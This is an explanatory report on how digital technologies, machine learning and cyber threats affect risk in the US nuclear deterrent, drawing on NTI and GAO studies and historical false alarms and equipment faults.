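# Digital and emerging technologies in the US nuclear deterrent: how they change risk, and how to tell which uses are riskier

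## What the US nuclear deterrent consists of and what is being digitised

The US nuclear deterrent consists of nuclear warheads, the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, and the systems that warn of attack, plan strikes, pass orders and keep the weapons in working condition. Its purpose is to discourage other countries from using nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. No attacker could be sure of destroying every US weapon in a first strike, so any attacker would have to expect retaliation. Much of the equipment dates from the 1970s and 1980s. The United States is now replacing most of it with equipment that contains far more software, including some whose behaviour engineers did not write out line by line.

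There is no general answer to whether this makes a nuclear disaster more or less likely. An automatic switch for backup power and a program that helps to judge whether missiles are on their way are both automation, but they can go wrong in very different ways. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published an early attempt to survey the whole field, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020). It concluded that the risks were "hard to quantify, but clearly some applications are higher risk than others". An application here means one technology put to one use in one place in the deterrent.

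### Submarines, missiles, bombers and warheads

The US has three kinds of long-range nuclear delivery system, which planners call the triad. Fourteen Ohio-class submarines carry Trident D5 ballistic missiles. They are the part of the triad most likely to survive a first strike because an enemy cannot easily find them at sea. Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stand in silos around three air bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Their crews can launch them within minutes, but the silos are fixed and opponents know where they are. B-52 and B-2 bombers are much slower, so a president can send them up as a visible signal and then call them back. Some shorter-range fighter aircraft can also drop nuclear bombs.

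*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads as of February 2026. Fewer than half of these are ready on missiles or at bases. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,770 deployed warheads, also from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2024, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues divided the same total into roughly 970 warheads on submarine missiles, 400 on ICBMs, 300 at bomber bases in the United States and about 100 at bases in Europe. The military owns the delivery systems, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, builds and refurbishes the warheads.

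### The chain of command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures that link the president to these forces. It is easiest to understand as a chain of six steps.

1. **Detect.** Satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight.
2. **Assess.** Crews at processing and command centres work out whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they are heading.
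3. **Confer.** Senior officers and advisers join the president on a conference call, describe the attack and set out the options.
4. **Decide.** The president, who alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, orders a strike or declines to.
5. **Transmit.** Command posts send a coded order, the Emergency Action Message, over several separate routes, among them landlines, radio, satellites and aircraft.
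6. **Execute.** Crews check that the order is authentic, and launch.

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so in the worst case the first four steps have to fit into a fraction of that time. All four steps already use software, some of it old. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries Emergency Action Messages, entered service in 1963 and until 2019 still used floppy disks on a computer of 1970s design. Dumbacher and Stoutland cite an estimate that more than 150 existing NC3 systems need either substantial modernisation or connection to the new submarines, missiles and aircraft. Old and new systems will have to work together for many years. For example, an old radio system may need an interface to a new bomber even if the Air Force plans to retire the radio before the bomber fleet is complete.

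### Always and never

Everybody who designs or runs these systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the president properly orders their use, and never detonate or launch otherwise. Specialists call this the always/never requirement, and meeting one part of it can make the other harder to meet.

Safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons can also block or delay authorised use. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew if an attack cuts the radio link before they receive the code. Requiring satellites and radars to agree before a warning counts means fewer false alarms reach the president, but it also lets an enemy delay a true alarm by blinding the radars. Software changes raise the same problem. A program that forwards warnings faster leaves more time for a decision, but if the speed comes from dropping a human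 check, a false warning is also more likely to get through.

Some changes avoid this trade-off. A less noisy radio link, for example, makes an order less likely to be lost or garbled. But when an official says an upgrade makes the deterrent "more reliable", it is worth asking which half of the requirement it serves and how it affects the other.

Deterrence also depends on the confidence that US leaders and their adversaries place in the weapons, as Dumbacher and Stoutland point out, so a weakness can do damage before it causes a failure. A president who suspects that the command network will not survive an attack has a reason to act early, and an adversary who suspects the same may have a reason to strike.

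### What NTI counted

The main argument for digitising the deterrent is that its existing equipment is wearing out and needs replacing. In 2016 Ashton Carter, then secretary of defense, argued that the US had to replace its delivery systems or lose them. A replacement designed today will be digital whether or not anyone sees a strategic advantage in that.

Dumbacher and Stoutland examined a sample of 46 modernisation programmes to find out how far digitisation had gone. They compared the fiscal year 2020 and 2021 budget requests of the Air Force, Navy, Space Force and National Nuclear Security Administration with other public documents. NTI staff also interviewed 17 specialists in defence, cyber security and nuclear technology in spring and summer 2020.

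| Service or department | Programmes | New digital components | Automation or machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| Space Force | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Navy | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Department of Energy | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 41 | 11 |

Nearly half of the programmes reviewed served both nuclear and conventional missions. The B-52 and the B-21 can carry either kind of weapon, and the early-warning ground stations process data from sensors designed to detect more than nuclear launches.

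The figure of 41 out of 46 shows how widespread the change is but gives almost no information about danger, because "digital components" covers items as different as new cockpit monitors, a message service meant to handle 100 million messages a day, and the B61-12 bomb, the first of its family with a digital interface to the aircraft. (Aircraft with only the older analogue connection can still drop the bomb, but without its new guidance.) The last column combines fixed-rule automation with machine learning, so nobody can work out from it how many programmes involved machine learning. The figures count budget programmes, so *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* (Dumbacher, 2021) was imprecise when it described the result as almost 90 percent of "weapons systems".

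The gaps in the sample matter more. NTI used no classified material, and budget requests describe plans that may not reach the field. The Department of Energy publishes less about its programmes than the military services do, which may partly explain its count of zero. Most seriously, many NC3 modernisation efforts were not counted because they did not appear as separate programmes in the budgets. The survey therefore covers NC3 worst, even though that is where software comes closest to a launch decision. Six years later, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described the extent to which AI and machine learning are entering NC3 systems as an area of growing uncertainty in its 2026 yearbook.

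NTI found no sign that the United States was considering a "dead hand", a system able to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. This finding rests on public documents, which are weaker evidence than secret ones would be, but it fits what officials have said in public.

### Where the replacements stand in late 2026

Sentinel, the successor to Minuteman III, is in the most visible trouble. Its costs exceeded a statutory limit in January 2024, and the Pentagon then withdrew the programme's approval for full development, according to the *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. On 5 December 2026 a new approval was near but had not been granted (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). Officials blame the overruns on construction, not the missile. The Air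 Force now intends to dig 450 new silos, up to 120 of them on land it would have to buy (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The software is in poor shape too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that programmers had written about 18 percent of the code, that the programme had no approved cyber security strategy, and that more code than expected would need nuclear certification, the formal process by which the military approves equipment and software for use with nuclear weapons. Engineers have assembled an inert missile on a test pad, and flight tests should begin in 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The Air Force hopes to field Sentinel in the early 2030s; in 2020 the planned date was 2028.

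The other replacements have raised less concern. *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress* (Defense Daily, 2026) reports that GAO found several nuclear programmes still advancing through development and testing. Shipyards are building the first Columbia-class submarine, which the Navy acknowledged in 2024 was more than a year late. The B-21 bomber first flew in November 2023 and entered low-rate production soon afterwards. NC3 has no single delivery date because it consists of several programmes. GAO assesses its warning satellites and the Navy's new airborne relay aircraft separately, and each has its own schedule.

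### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was enthusiastic about military AI but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Yet Dumbacher and Stoutland found budget requests for narrow uses of machine learning in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), such as spotting intrusions on Navy networks. These requests conflict with Shanahan's position if "AI in nuclear command and control" means any machine learning in the network, but not if it means a machine that launches missiles. Public statements often don't make clear which meaning is intended, so the kinds of automation need separating.

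Fixed-rule automation carries out instructions that a person wrote. In the Minuteman force, for example, old equipment had begun to switch between main and backup power when it should not, wearing out parts, and the Air Force planned a new unit that measures both supplies and switches automatically. The rule inside such a device has the form "if the incoming voltage falls below this value, change to standby". Engineers can read the rule, list the conditions it will face and test most of them. The rule may still be wrong, or run on faulty hardware, but someone can usually find out why the device acted as it did.

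In machine learning, the engineer instead supplies examples and a general form of model, and a fitting process sets the numbers. The simplest version is a straight line, y = a + bx, where the computer picks the a and b that bring the line closest to the known data points. A neural network that sorts images adjusts millions of numbers or more in a similar way, too many for anyone to read a rule from them. Dumbacher and Stoutland note that small changes in the input can produce a wrong classification, that a model that worked in one setting may fail in another, and that an adversary can craft data to fool it. They add that it is often unclear which features of the data drove the answer. This is a particular handicap in the nuclear field, where there are almost no examples of a real attack to learn from. Both the ground system for the new warning satellites and defensive cyber tools were due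 to use such methods.

Language models are a branch of machine learning that barely figured in defence planning in 2020, and NTI's survey does not cover them. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions. Unlike an image classifier, which picks from a short list of labels, a language model can take in and return almost any text, so testers cannot enumerate its outputs. Its false statements also read as fluently as its true ones. The same model can summarise intelligence and draft strike options, and these uses carry different risks.

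In practice, these kinds of technology are combined. A fixed rule may control when a learned model's output reaches an operator, and a language model may use conventional planning software for calculations. The kind of technology does not determine how much authority a system has. Most of the proposed uses are decision support, meaning the software gathers information, summarises it or recommends options while a person decides.

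### What risk means

Risk combines the likelihood that something goes wrong with the harm that follows if it does. When both can be expressed as numbers, the usual method is to multiply them for each kind of failure and add the products: R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …, where each p is the probability of one kind of failure over a given period and each c is the harm it would cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that a power switch malfunctions once in ten years and a warning classifier produces a seriously misleading alert once in a hundred years. The classifier fails a tenth as often but could easily be the riskier of the two. A failed power switch would strain equipment but not affect the launch controls, in NTI's assessment, whereas a false warning that nobody could explain might be catastrophic. A false warning causes a war only if the people and systems further along the chain fail to catch it, so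 the p in the formula is the probability of the whole sequence. That probability depends on where in the chain the software sits and on which people and systems could catch its errors. NTI's chart of the risks, a rough sketch without numbers, places backup power near the bottom and early warning near the top.

The always/never requirement means that each application has two likelihoods to estimate, one for failing to act and one for acting wrongly. A submarine that cannot receive a valid order and a missile that launches without one are both failures of the deterrent, but their consequences are so different in kind that a single "reliability" score would hide the difference. An upgrade can also make one kind of failure less likely while making the other more likely.

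## Faults in components and conventional software

A nuclear system can fail without enemy action. A wire works loose, a chip wears out, or a programmer leaves out a check. Such a fault does harm only if it produces a wrong output (such as a voltage or a number in a message), the next device accepts that output, and a person or machine then acts on it. Designers try to break this sequence in three main ways. They add redundancy, so that a second device or route does the job when the first fails. They give equipment a safe default state, which it enters when it loses power or receives nonsense. They also require human checks, in which someone compares the output with other evidence before acting.

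Safe defaults are harder to choose for nuclear weapons than for most machines. A railway signal can be designed to turn red when it fails, which at worst delays a train. A missile that shuts down at the first sign of trouble meets the "never" half of the always/never requirement, but it may not launch when ordered, which violates the "always" half.

### The power switch and the silo fire

The automatic power switch for the Minuteman force is among the most harmless pieces of nuclear equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Minuteman Squadrons* (2019), a budget document, describes the old system as having three parts: the switch, a diesel generator for standby power, and a processor whose software measured both power supplies and controlled the switch. The processor was causing needless switching that wore out parts, and nobody could repair or reprogram it because the necessary technical data did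 not exist. The contacts in the switch were also past their service life. The new programme replaces all three parts.

Dumbacher and Stoutland seem right that a failed unit would not affect the launch controls, since it only chooses between sources of electricity. But the Air Force planned to install the unit at every silo and launch centre, so a design flaw would be present at all of them at once. Faulty power equipment can also cause worse problems than strain on other parts.

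On 23 May 2008 a thunderstorm cut mains power to a Minuteman silo in the F.E. Warren missile field, and the silo switched to its batteries as intended. The U.S. Air Force's *Missile Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the fire that followed to a battery charger with a loose wire on a capacitor. The charger had been overcharging the batteries for up to eleven weeks, which filled the equipment room with hydrogen, and a spark from the loose connection ignited it. The fire charred the cable that connects the missile to its support equipment. The crew received a power alarm and several others, most of which cleared within about six hours. Nobody knew there had been a fire until a maintenance team went in five days later.

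The missile stayed on alert, nobody was hurt, and the damage came to about $1 million. The fire mainly threatened the missile's ability to work when ordered, and nothing in the board's account suggests that the fire could have caused a launch. Two improvements had made the fire possible. Technicians had rebuilt the charger to remove capacitors containing toxic chemicals, and a new climate-control system had stopped the flow of fresh air that might have diluted the hydrogen.

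### The B61-12 and its five-dollar capacitor

The best-known component problem in the B61-12 bomb did not involve its new digital interface. The interface serves the guidance system in the bomb's tail kit, which U.S. Air Force (2019) testimony described as unaffected and on schedule. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that tests of the kit since 2016 had produced no reliability failures. Since the bomb also works without guidance, a fault in the digital link would presumably reduce its accuracy before affecting anything else.

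The problem was in some capacitors, small parts that store electric charge, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had bought commercially for about $5 each. Charles Verdon, who ran the agency's weapons programmes, explained it at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (2020). The capacitors had passed every test of whether they worked at the time, including flight tests of the complete weapon. Engineers then stressed them beyond their planned use to find out whether they would still work after 20 to 30 years, and a few did not pass. An expert panel advised replacing them all. The replacements cost about $75 each and meet a stricter standard.

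Verdon put the delay at 18 to 20 months and the cost at $600 million to $700 million for the B61-12, plus $120 million to $150 million for a submarine warhead that used the same kind of part. He hoped to find the money elsewhere in the weapons budget. He said the main cause was that NNSA had underestimated how much a single supplier's parts can vary between production lots, even without tampering. This variation matters more than it did during the Cold War, when about 30 percent of warhead components came from outside the nuclear complex. By 2019, about 70 percent did.

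Dumbacher and Stoutland fairly present the episode as a warning about commercial parts. It also shows that testing worked, because the stress tests caught the weakness before production began. Catching it led to the delay and the expense, but if the tests had missed it, the bomb might have failed to work decades later, perhaps with nobody aware of the problem.

### False attacks on the warning displays

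In 1980, a much cheaper part caused a more frightening failure because it was in the computers of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian organisation that assesses missile warnings from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. These computers had already raised one serious false alarm.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of the computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live display. Press reports instead blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake.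 NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

NORAD could fix the problem without fully understanding it. It had been testing software on the same system it used to watch for real attacks. To separate the two, it built a test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). After that, simulated attacks could not reach the live displays.

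The second alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles too.

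The cause was a faulty chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that its lines to them were open, NORAD sent a continuous stream of filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. One wrong digit was enough to turn a filler message into a report of nuclear attack. No software compared the outgoing messages with the data that had gone into them, and NORAD's own staff had no display of what they were sending.

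Human checks and redundancy contained the error. The warning satellites and one of the coastal radars sent data directly to all four command posts, and those data showed no attack. The missile counts changed in ways they would not in a real attack, and they differed between posts. Within minutes, staff at every post had concluded that the counts were false. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the alert procedure was already under way.

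Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the system produced the false attack warning again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. GAO lists this among the occasions when senior officers held a threat assessment conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says the alarm did not reach that level.

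Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again under test, so the chip is the likely cause but not a proven one. GAO put more weight on the missing software checks. This seems the more useful diagnosis, because occasional chip failures are unavoidable, but the message format that let a failed chip produce an attack warning was a design choice. NORAD changed the format, added a display of outgoing messages, and installed error-checking code to detect altered digits. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

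Hart and Goldwater firmly denied that the United States had been "close to unleashing nuclear war" in these incidents, while GAO (1985) told Congress that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of ordering a strike. Officers had never convened a missile attack conference, the final stage, which brings in the president. They also had plenty of practice at dismissing false signals, having held 78 conferences in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America.

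But the checks worked partly because the timing was lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same false alarm could have gone much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the track of one appeared to point towards the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have been detecting real launches.

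It also helped that the errors in June were random. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have looked much more like a real one, which may partly explain why the response went further. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews would have recognised a real attack in time if it had followed a burst of stray data.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the force at the time. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), the Pentagon's own account, reports that the outage lasted nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said that one launch centre had transmitted in the wrong time slot, which disrupted traffic on the shared line. The Air Force denied early news reports of a power failure.

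The Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* reports that investigators found a replacement circuit card in a launch system computer was an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated in its slot. The same thing had happened in 1998. The Air Force never adopted a recommendation made after that incident to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after changing any of them, to see whether one stuck up.

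These missiles were connected to five launch centres, but all five used the same network of buried cables, and one badly timed transmitter jammed it for all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. It can undo most of the benefit of a backup. For example, if two channels each fail on one occasion in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million occasions. If one in ten of each channel's failures comes from a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in ten thousand occasions, a hundred times as often.

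The Air Force had a backup that avoided the cables, an airborne launch centre that could have sent orders to the silos by radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the spokesman as saying that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch and that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". The first claim is easy to accept, because losing contact left the missiles in their silos. The second depends on the aircraft being available and its equipment working. Meanwhile, security teams had to check all 50 sites in person, which took several hours.

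A part's price and complexity are poor guides to the danger it poses. The B61-12 capacitor problem cost hundreds of millions of dollars but raised concern only about the budget. The NORAD chip and the Warren circuit card were no more sophisticated than the capacitor, but each could corrupt or block information that many people depended on, with few checks between the part and those people.

### Old equipment as the baseline

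Old equipment fails too, so these faults are not a reason to leave it alone. In 2019 the Air Force was buying parts to keep Minuteman III running through 2030. With Sentinel years late, it has since asked industry about supporting the missile's guidance system until 2050, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running*. Spare parts are already a problem. Air University's *Nuclear Sustainment* lists motor generators that the supply system cannot provide and a shortage of weapon system processors that lasted more than two years. The supply system responded only after launch centres had gone out of action. The airborne launch equipment that served as the backup in 2010 was due for replacement by 2024 because the Air Force was struggling to maintain it.

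So the right comparison is between the new system and the old one over the same years. A standard of zero risk would rule out every replacement, including the power switch. The old system's risk when new would be an equally misleading baseline, since worn parts fail more often and the people who know how to repair them retire.

But new equipment can be unreliable too, usually in its early years, before its users have found the design errors. NORAD's computers, installed under a modernisation programme, came on line in 1979, the year of the first big false alarm. GAO did not expect the system to reach its initial operating standard until November 1981, five years late. It had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, running on standard military machines that GAO considered inadequate for the job. Some of the newer Minuteman support equipment has also done badly. According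 to Air University, a replacement for the vehicle that carries and loads the missiles is years behind schedule and failed "on first contact".

The old and new power switches are easy to compare because the old one was malfunctioning, nobody could repair it, and the new one does a single job that engineers can test. Warning software is harder to judge. Operators have had decades to learn how the old system fails, and many of their checks exist because of particular past failures. A replacement may fail less often, but operators could still miss its failures if those checks were not built to detect them.

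## Intrusion, tampering and data corruption

Officers quickly recognized the attack warning of June 1980 as false, partly because its errors were random. Someone faking an attack would keep the missile counts steady, show the same counts at every command post, and wait for a week when real missiles were being fired.

Attackers look for and exploit many of the same weak points that faults expose. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), they usually study a system, get in by the easiest route and then widen their access. They can combine several flaws that each look minor. Once they have full access, they may wait for a suitable moment to act.

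An attacker's ability to wait matters a great deal in the nuclear case, because an attacker who already has access can choose to act during a crisis. If a decade includes one dangerous crisis lasting two weeks, a random fault that occurs once in that decade has about a 1 in 260 chance of falling within it.

Backups also help less against an attacker than against accidental faults. Two channels with unrelated faults rarely fail together, but an attacker who has broken one channel will go on to attack the other. If the same stolen password opens both, the second is almost certain to fail too.

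US missile warning has a safeguard that looks good by this standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites, which would be hard to fool at the same time. But another system combines their data into a single assessment, and tampering at that stage could produce a false picture even if both sensors worked perfectly. The chip that failed in 1980 was also downstream of the sensors, and the command posts could recognize the false alarm because they also saw the sensor data directly.

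### Ways in

Digital equipment gives attackers more ways in than the equipment it replaces. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) says that many NC3 components used analogue technology and are only now moving to digital designs. He writes that network and supply-chain security are "problems that were different or not present for the legacy analog systems".

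Attackers can get in earliest through the supply chain, by altering a part or a program before the military receives it. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a report on risks to the agency's industrial base, says that contractors make or buy thousands of parts and components for the nuclear stockpile. The B61-12 capacitors were weak by accident, and finding the weakness still took unusual stress tests. A sabotaged part designed to pass the tests would be harder to catch.

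Cutting a system off from outside networks does not close every route into it. Technicians still connect test equipment and storage devices, which may previously have been connected to something else. Many systems are also less isolated than their managers believe. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer because they typically had no direct internet connection. GAO pointed out that a weapon may connect to an electrical system that is directly connected to the internet, and that radio and radar receivers also take in data from outside. It gave the example of the retailer Target, whose payment system had no direct internet connection. Attackers reached that system in 2013 through a heating and refrigeration contractor.

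A tampered software update can be mistaken for a genuine one, which is a reason to take time testing each update. But delay leaves a known vulnerability open, and attackers can learn from the published fix where it is. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, although fully testing one could take months. Some weapons in the field receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

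Attackers can also be insiders, who have permission to use the system, or what the Pentagon calls near-siders, who have no permission but can physically reach the equipment, such as a visitor touring a ship. In one assessment, a weapon system kept remote intruders out but failed to stop insiders or near-siders.

### What an attack could do

The most obvious effect is loss of access. If a crew cannot use a radio or a planning system during a crisis, this weakens the "always" half of the always/never requirement, as happened when 50 missiles dropped out of contact in 2010. False data can weaken either half. A fake warning could push leaders towards a launch, and an altered status report could hide that some missiles are not working.

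Dumbacher and Stoutland also list interference with the physical security systems that protect nuclear weapons. Alarms and cameras increasingly depend on software, and guards who receive false alarms every night may respond more slowly. They cite a related finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that poor security practices had left missile defence sites open to physical and cyber threats.

Loss of confidence in a system may be the easiest effect for an adversary to achieve, since an intrusion can cause it without damaging anything. If investigators find unauthorised software in one launch centre's equipment, commanders will want to know whether every other centre using the same equipment is affected, and proving them clean could take months. An adversary might achieve part of the same effect by falsely claiming an intrusion.

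An outsider would have to do much more than any of this to launch a missile, because crews check that an order is authentic before acting on it. Misleading the people who give the orders or advise the president looks easier.

Besides keeping messages secret, cryptography can show that an order or a software update comes from the right sender and that nobody has changed it. If several communication routes used separate cables, satellites and aircraft but relied on the same algorithm for this, a weakness in the algorithm would be a common-cause failure affecting all of them.

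### GAO's findings on weapon systems

GAO published the best-known public evidence in October 2018. It reviewed the Pentagon's own security tests of major weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and found that nearly all the programmes that underwent operational testing had flaws that could endanger the mission. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password.

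The failures to detect intrusions are more worrying than the password problems. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In one case the intrusion detector picked up the testers, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team imitated an attack by rebooting a system, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

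These results are old and need careful interpretation. GAO did not name the weapons, so nobody outside government can say how many, if any, were nuclear. The weapons were still in development, so their makers had time to fix the flaws before fielding them. Some officials complained that the testers had received more information than a real enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this because a real enemy could spend years on an attack, while one test team had 41 hours. I find their argument more convincing for nuclear systems, which would attract the most capable and patient attackers.

 

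There is less public evidence on nuclear equipment. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that testers of the B61-12's tail kit found a cyber vulnerability in one component and thought it could probably be reduced or removed without much time or money. Public documents for at least four of the 46 programmes they surveyed described no programme-specific cyber security measures, and these programmes relied on department-wide resources.

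### Warhead factories and warhead software

GAO later looked at NNSA, which builds the warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the agency had six basic practices in place, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risk and monitoring it continuously. It judged three kinds of technology separately:

| Technology | What it includes | GAO's finding in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
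| Traditional IT | Computers, including those used to design weapons | NNSA had four practices fully in place and two partly |
| Operational technology | Manufacturing equipment and building controls | NNSA had none fully in place |
| Nuclear weapons IT | IT inside weapons or in contact with them | NNSA had most in place or under way, but no strategy for cyber risks specific to weapons |

Supervision of suppliers was also inconsistent. NNSA required its seven main contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three did not believe their contracts obliged them to.

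GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reported that NNSA was still working towards a list of the systems it needed to protect. The agency thought its factories and laboratories could have hundreds of thousands of them. It had asked each site to assess a single system or component as a learning exercise. Officials said that current warheads, by contrast, generally contain little vulnerable IT. That is because they are old, so the risk may grow as newer designs enter the stockpile after 2030.

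NNSA has acted on all nine recommendations that GAO made in 2022. It completed a cyber strategy for weapons in September 2023 and issued a revised security directive, with clearer duties for contractors, in September 2024. This is progress, but mostly in the form of strategies, plans and rules. Officials told GAO in 2018 that attempts to break into a system are a better guide to its security than compliance documents are, and that is surely true of NNSA's systems too.

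Little more recent information is public. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO's 2025 assessment of weapon programmes suggested that some NC3 systems might have cost and schedule problems. GAO's 2026 assessment found that Sentinel still had no approved cyber security strategy. The law requires the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. In January 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how well the department was reducing cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The announcement includes no findings.

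### Why fixing known flaws is not enough

In one test that GAO reviewed in 2018, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Fixing known flaws is therefore worthwhile, but Dumbacher and Stoutland are right that it cannot confirm that a system is free from compromise.

Fixing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. The attackers who broke into the US government's personnel office stayed for at least 14 months, and investigators later found more than 2,000 pieces of malicious software there. Fixing known flaws also doesn't help with a part that someone altered in the factory, because the alteration is not on any list of flaws. The lists are also incomplete because testers look for the easiest way in, not every way. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit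 parts and generally left out industrial control systems.

A clean inspection is reassuring only to the extent that the inspection was likely to detect a compromise. Let p be the probability that a system is compromised before it is inspected, and d the probability that an inspection detects an existing compromise. After an inspection that finds nothing, the probability of compromise is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If p is 10 percent and d is 90 percent, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If d is only 20 percent, the probability is still about 8 percent. Nobody knows p or d for a nuclear system, which is one reason why the likelihood of attack is hard to estimate statistically.

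Since 2014 the Pentagon has put more emphasis on resilience, which means identifying the most important parts of a system and keeping them working during an attack. This approach suits nuclear command well because it doesn't depend on proving that every component is uncompromised.

### Machine learning as a network guard

The red light that everyone ignored is a good reason to want better detection software. Dumbacher and Stoutland found that the Navy planned to use machine learning in the cyber defence of its NC3 networks, to see more clearly what is happening and respond faster to the most dangerous activity. A related programme combines current and historical information about the Navy's networks and their exposed points to find weaknesses and help correct them. NTI's chart puts cyber defence among the riskier uses, close to early warning, even though its purpose is protection.

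The reason is what the tool may do when it finds something. It might only alert a person, recommend a response and wait for approval, or act on its own, for example by blocking a connection, isolating a computer or installing a fix. Rear Admiral Danelle Barrett, who ran the Navy's cyber security division until 2019, wanted to automate anything that could protect the network at "Internet speed". The budget language that Dumbacher and Stoutland quote does not settle which actions would need a person's approval.

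Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose a tool examines a million connections a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. It will raise ten false alarms a day, or about 300 for each real intrusion if there is one intrusion a month. If the tool only alerts people, the false alarms waste their time and may frustrate them. If it can block connections without human approval, it will cut off ten legitimate ones a day.

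A model trained on peacetime traffic has few or no examples of crises in its data. In a crisis, message volumes jump, aircraft join the network and operators switch to backup routes, and the model could flag any of these changes as an intrusion. A tool that then isolated a relay station could block a valid order, and one that ran on several routes could make the same error on all of them. An attacker who knew what triggered the error might also provoke it.

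There is no public record of this happening in a nuclear network. The nearest evidence comes from tests that GAO reviewed, in which scanning alone shut down parts of some systems, and one team had to stop for safety reasons. Scanning is a routine defensive measure as well as an attacker's first step.

### Nuclear personnel and commercial data

An attacker can also target the people who operate the weapons. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology for NTI, one of whom said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it" (*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, 2025).

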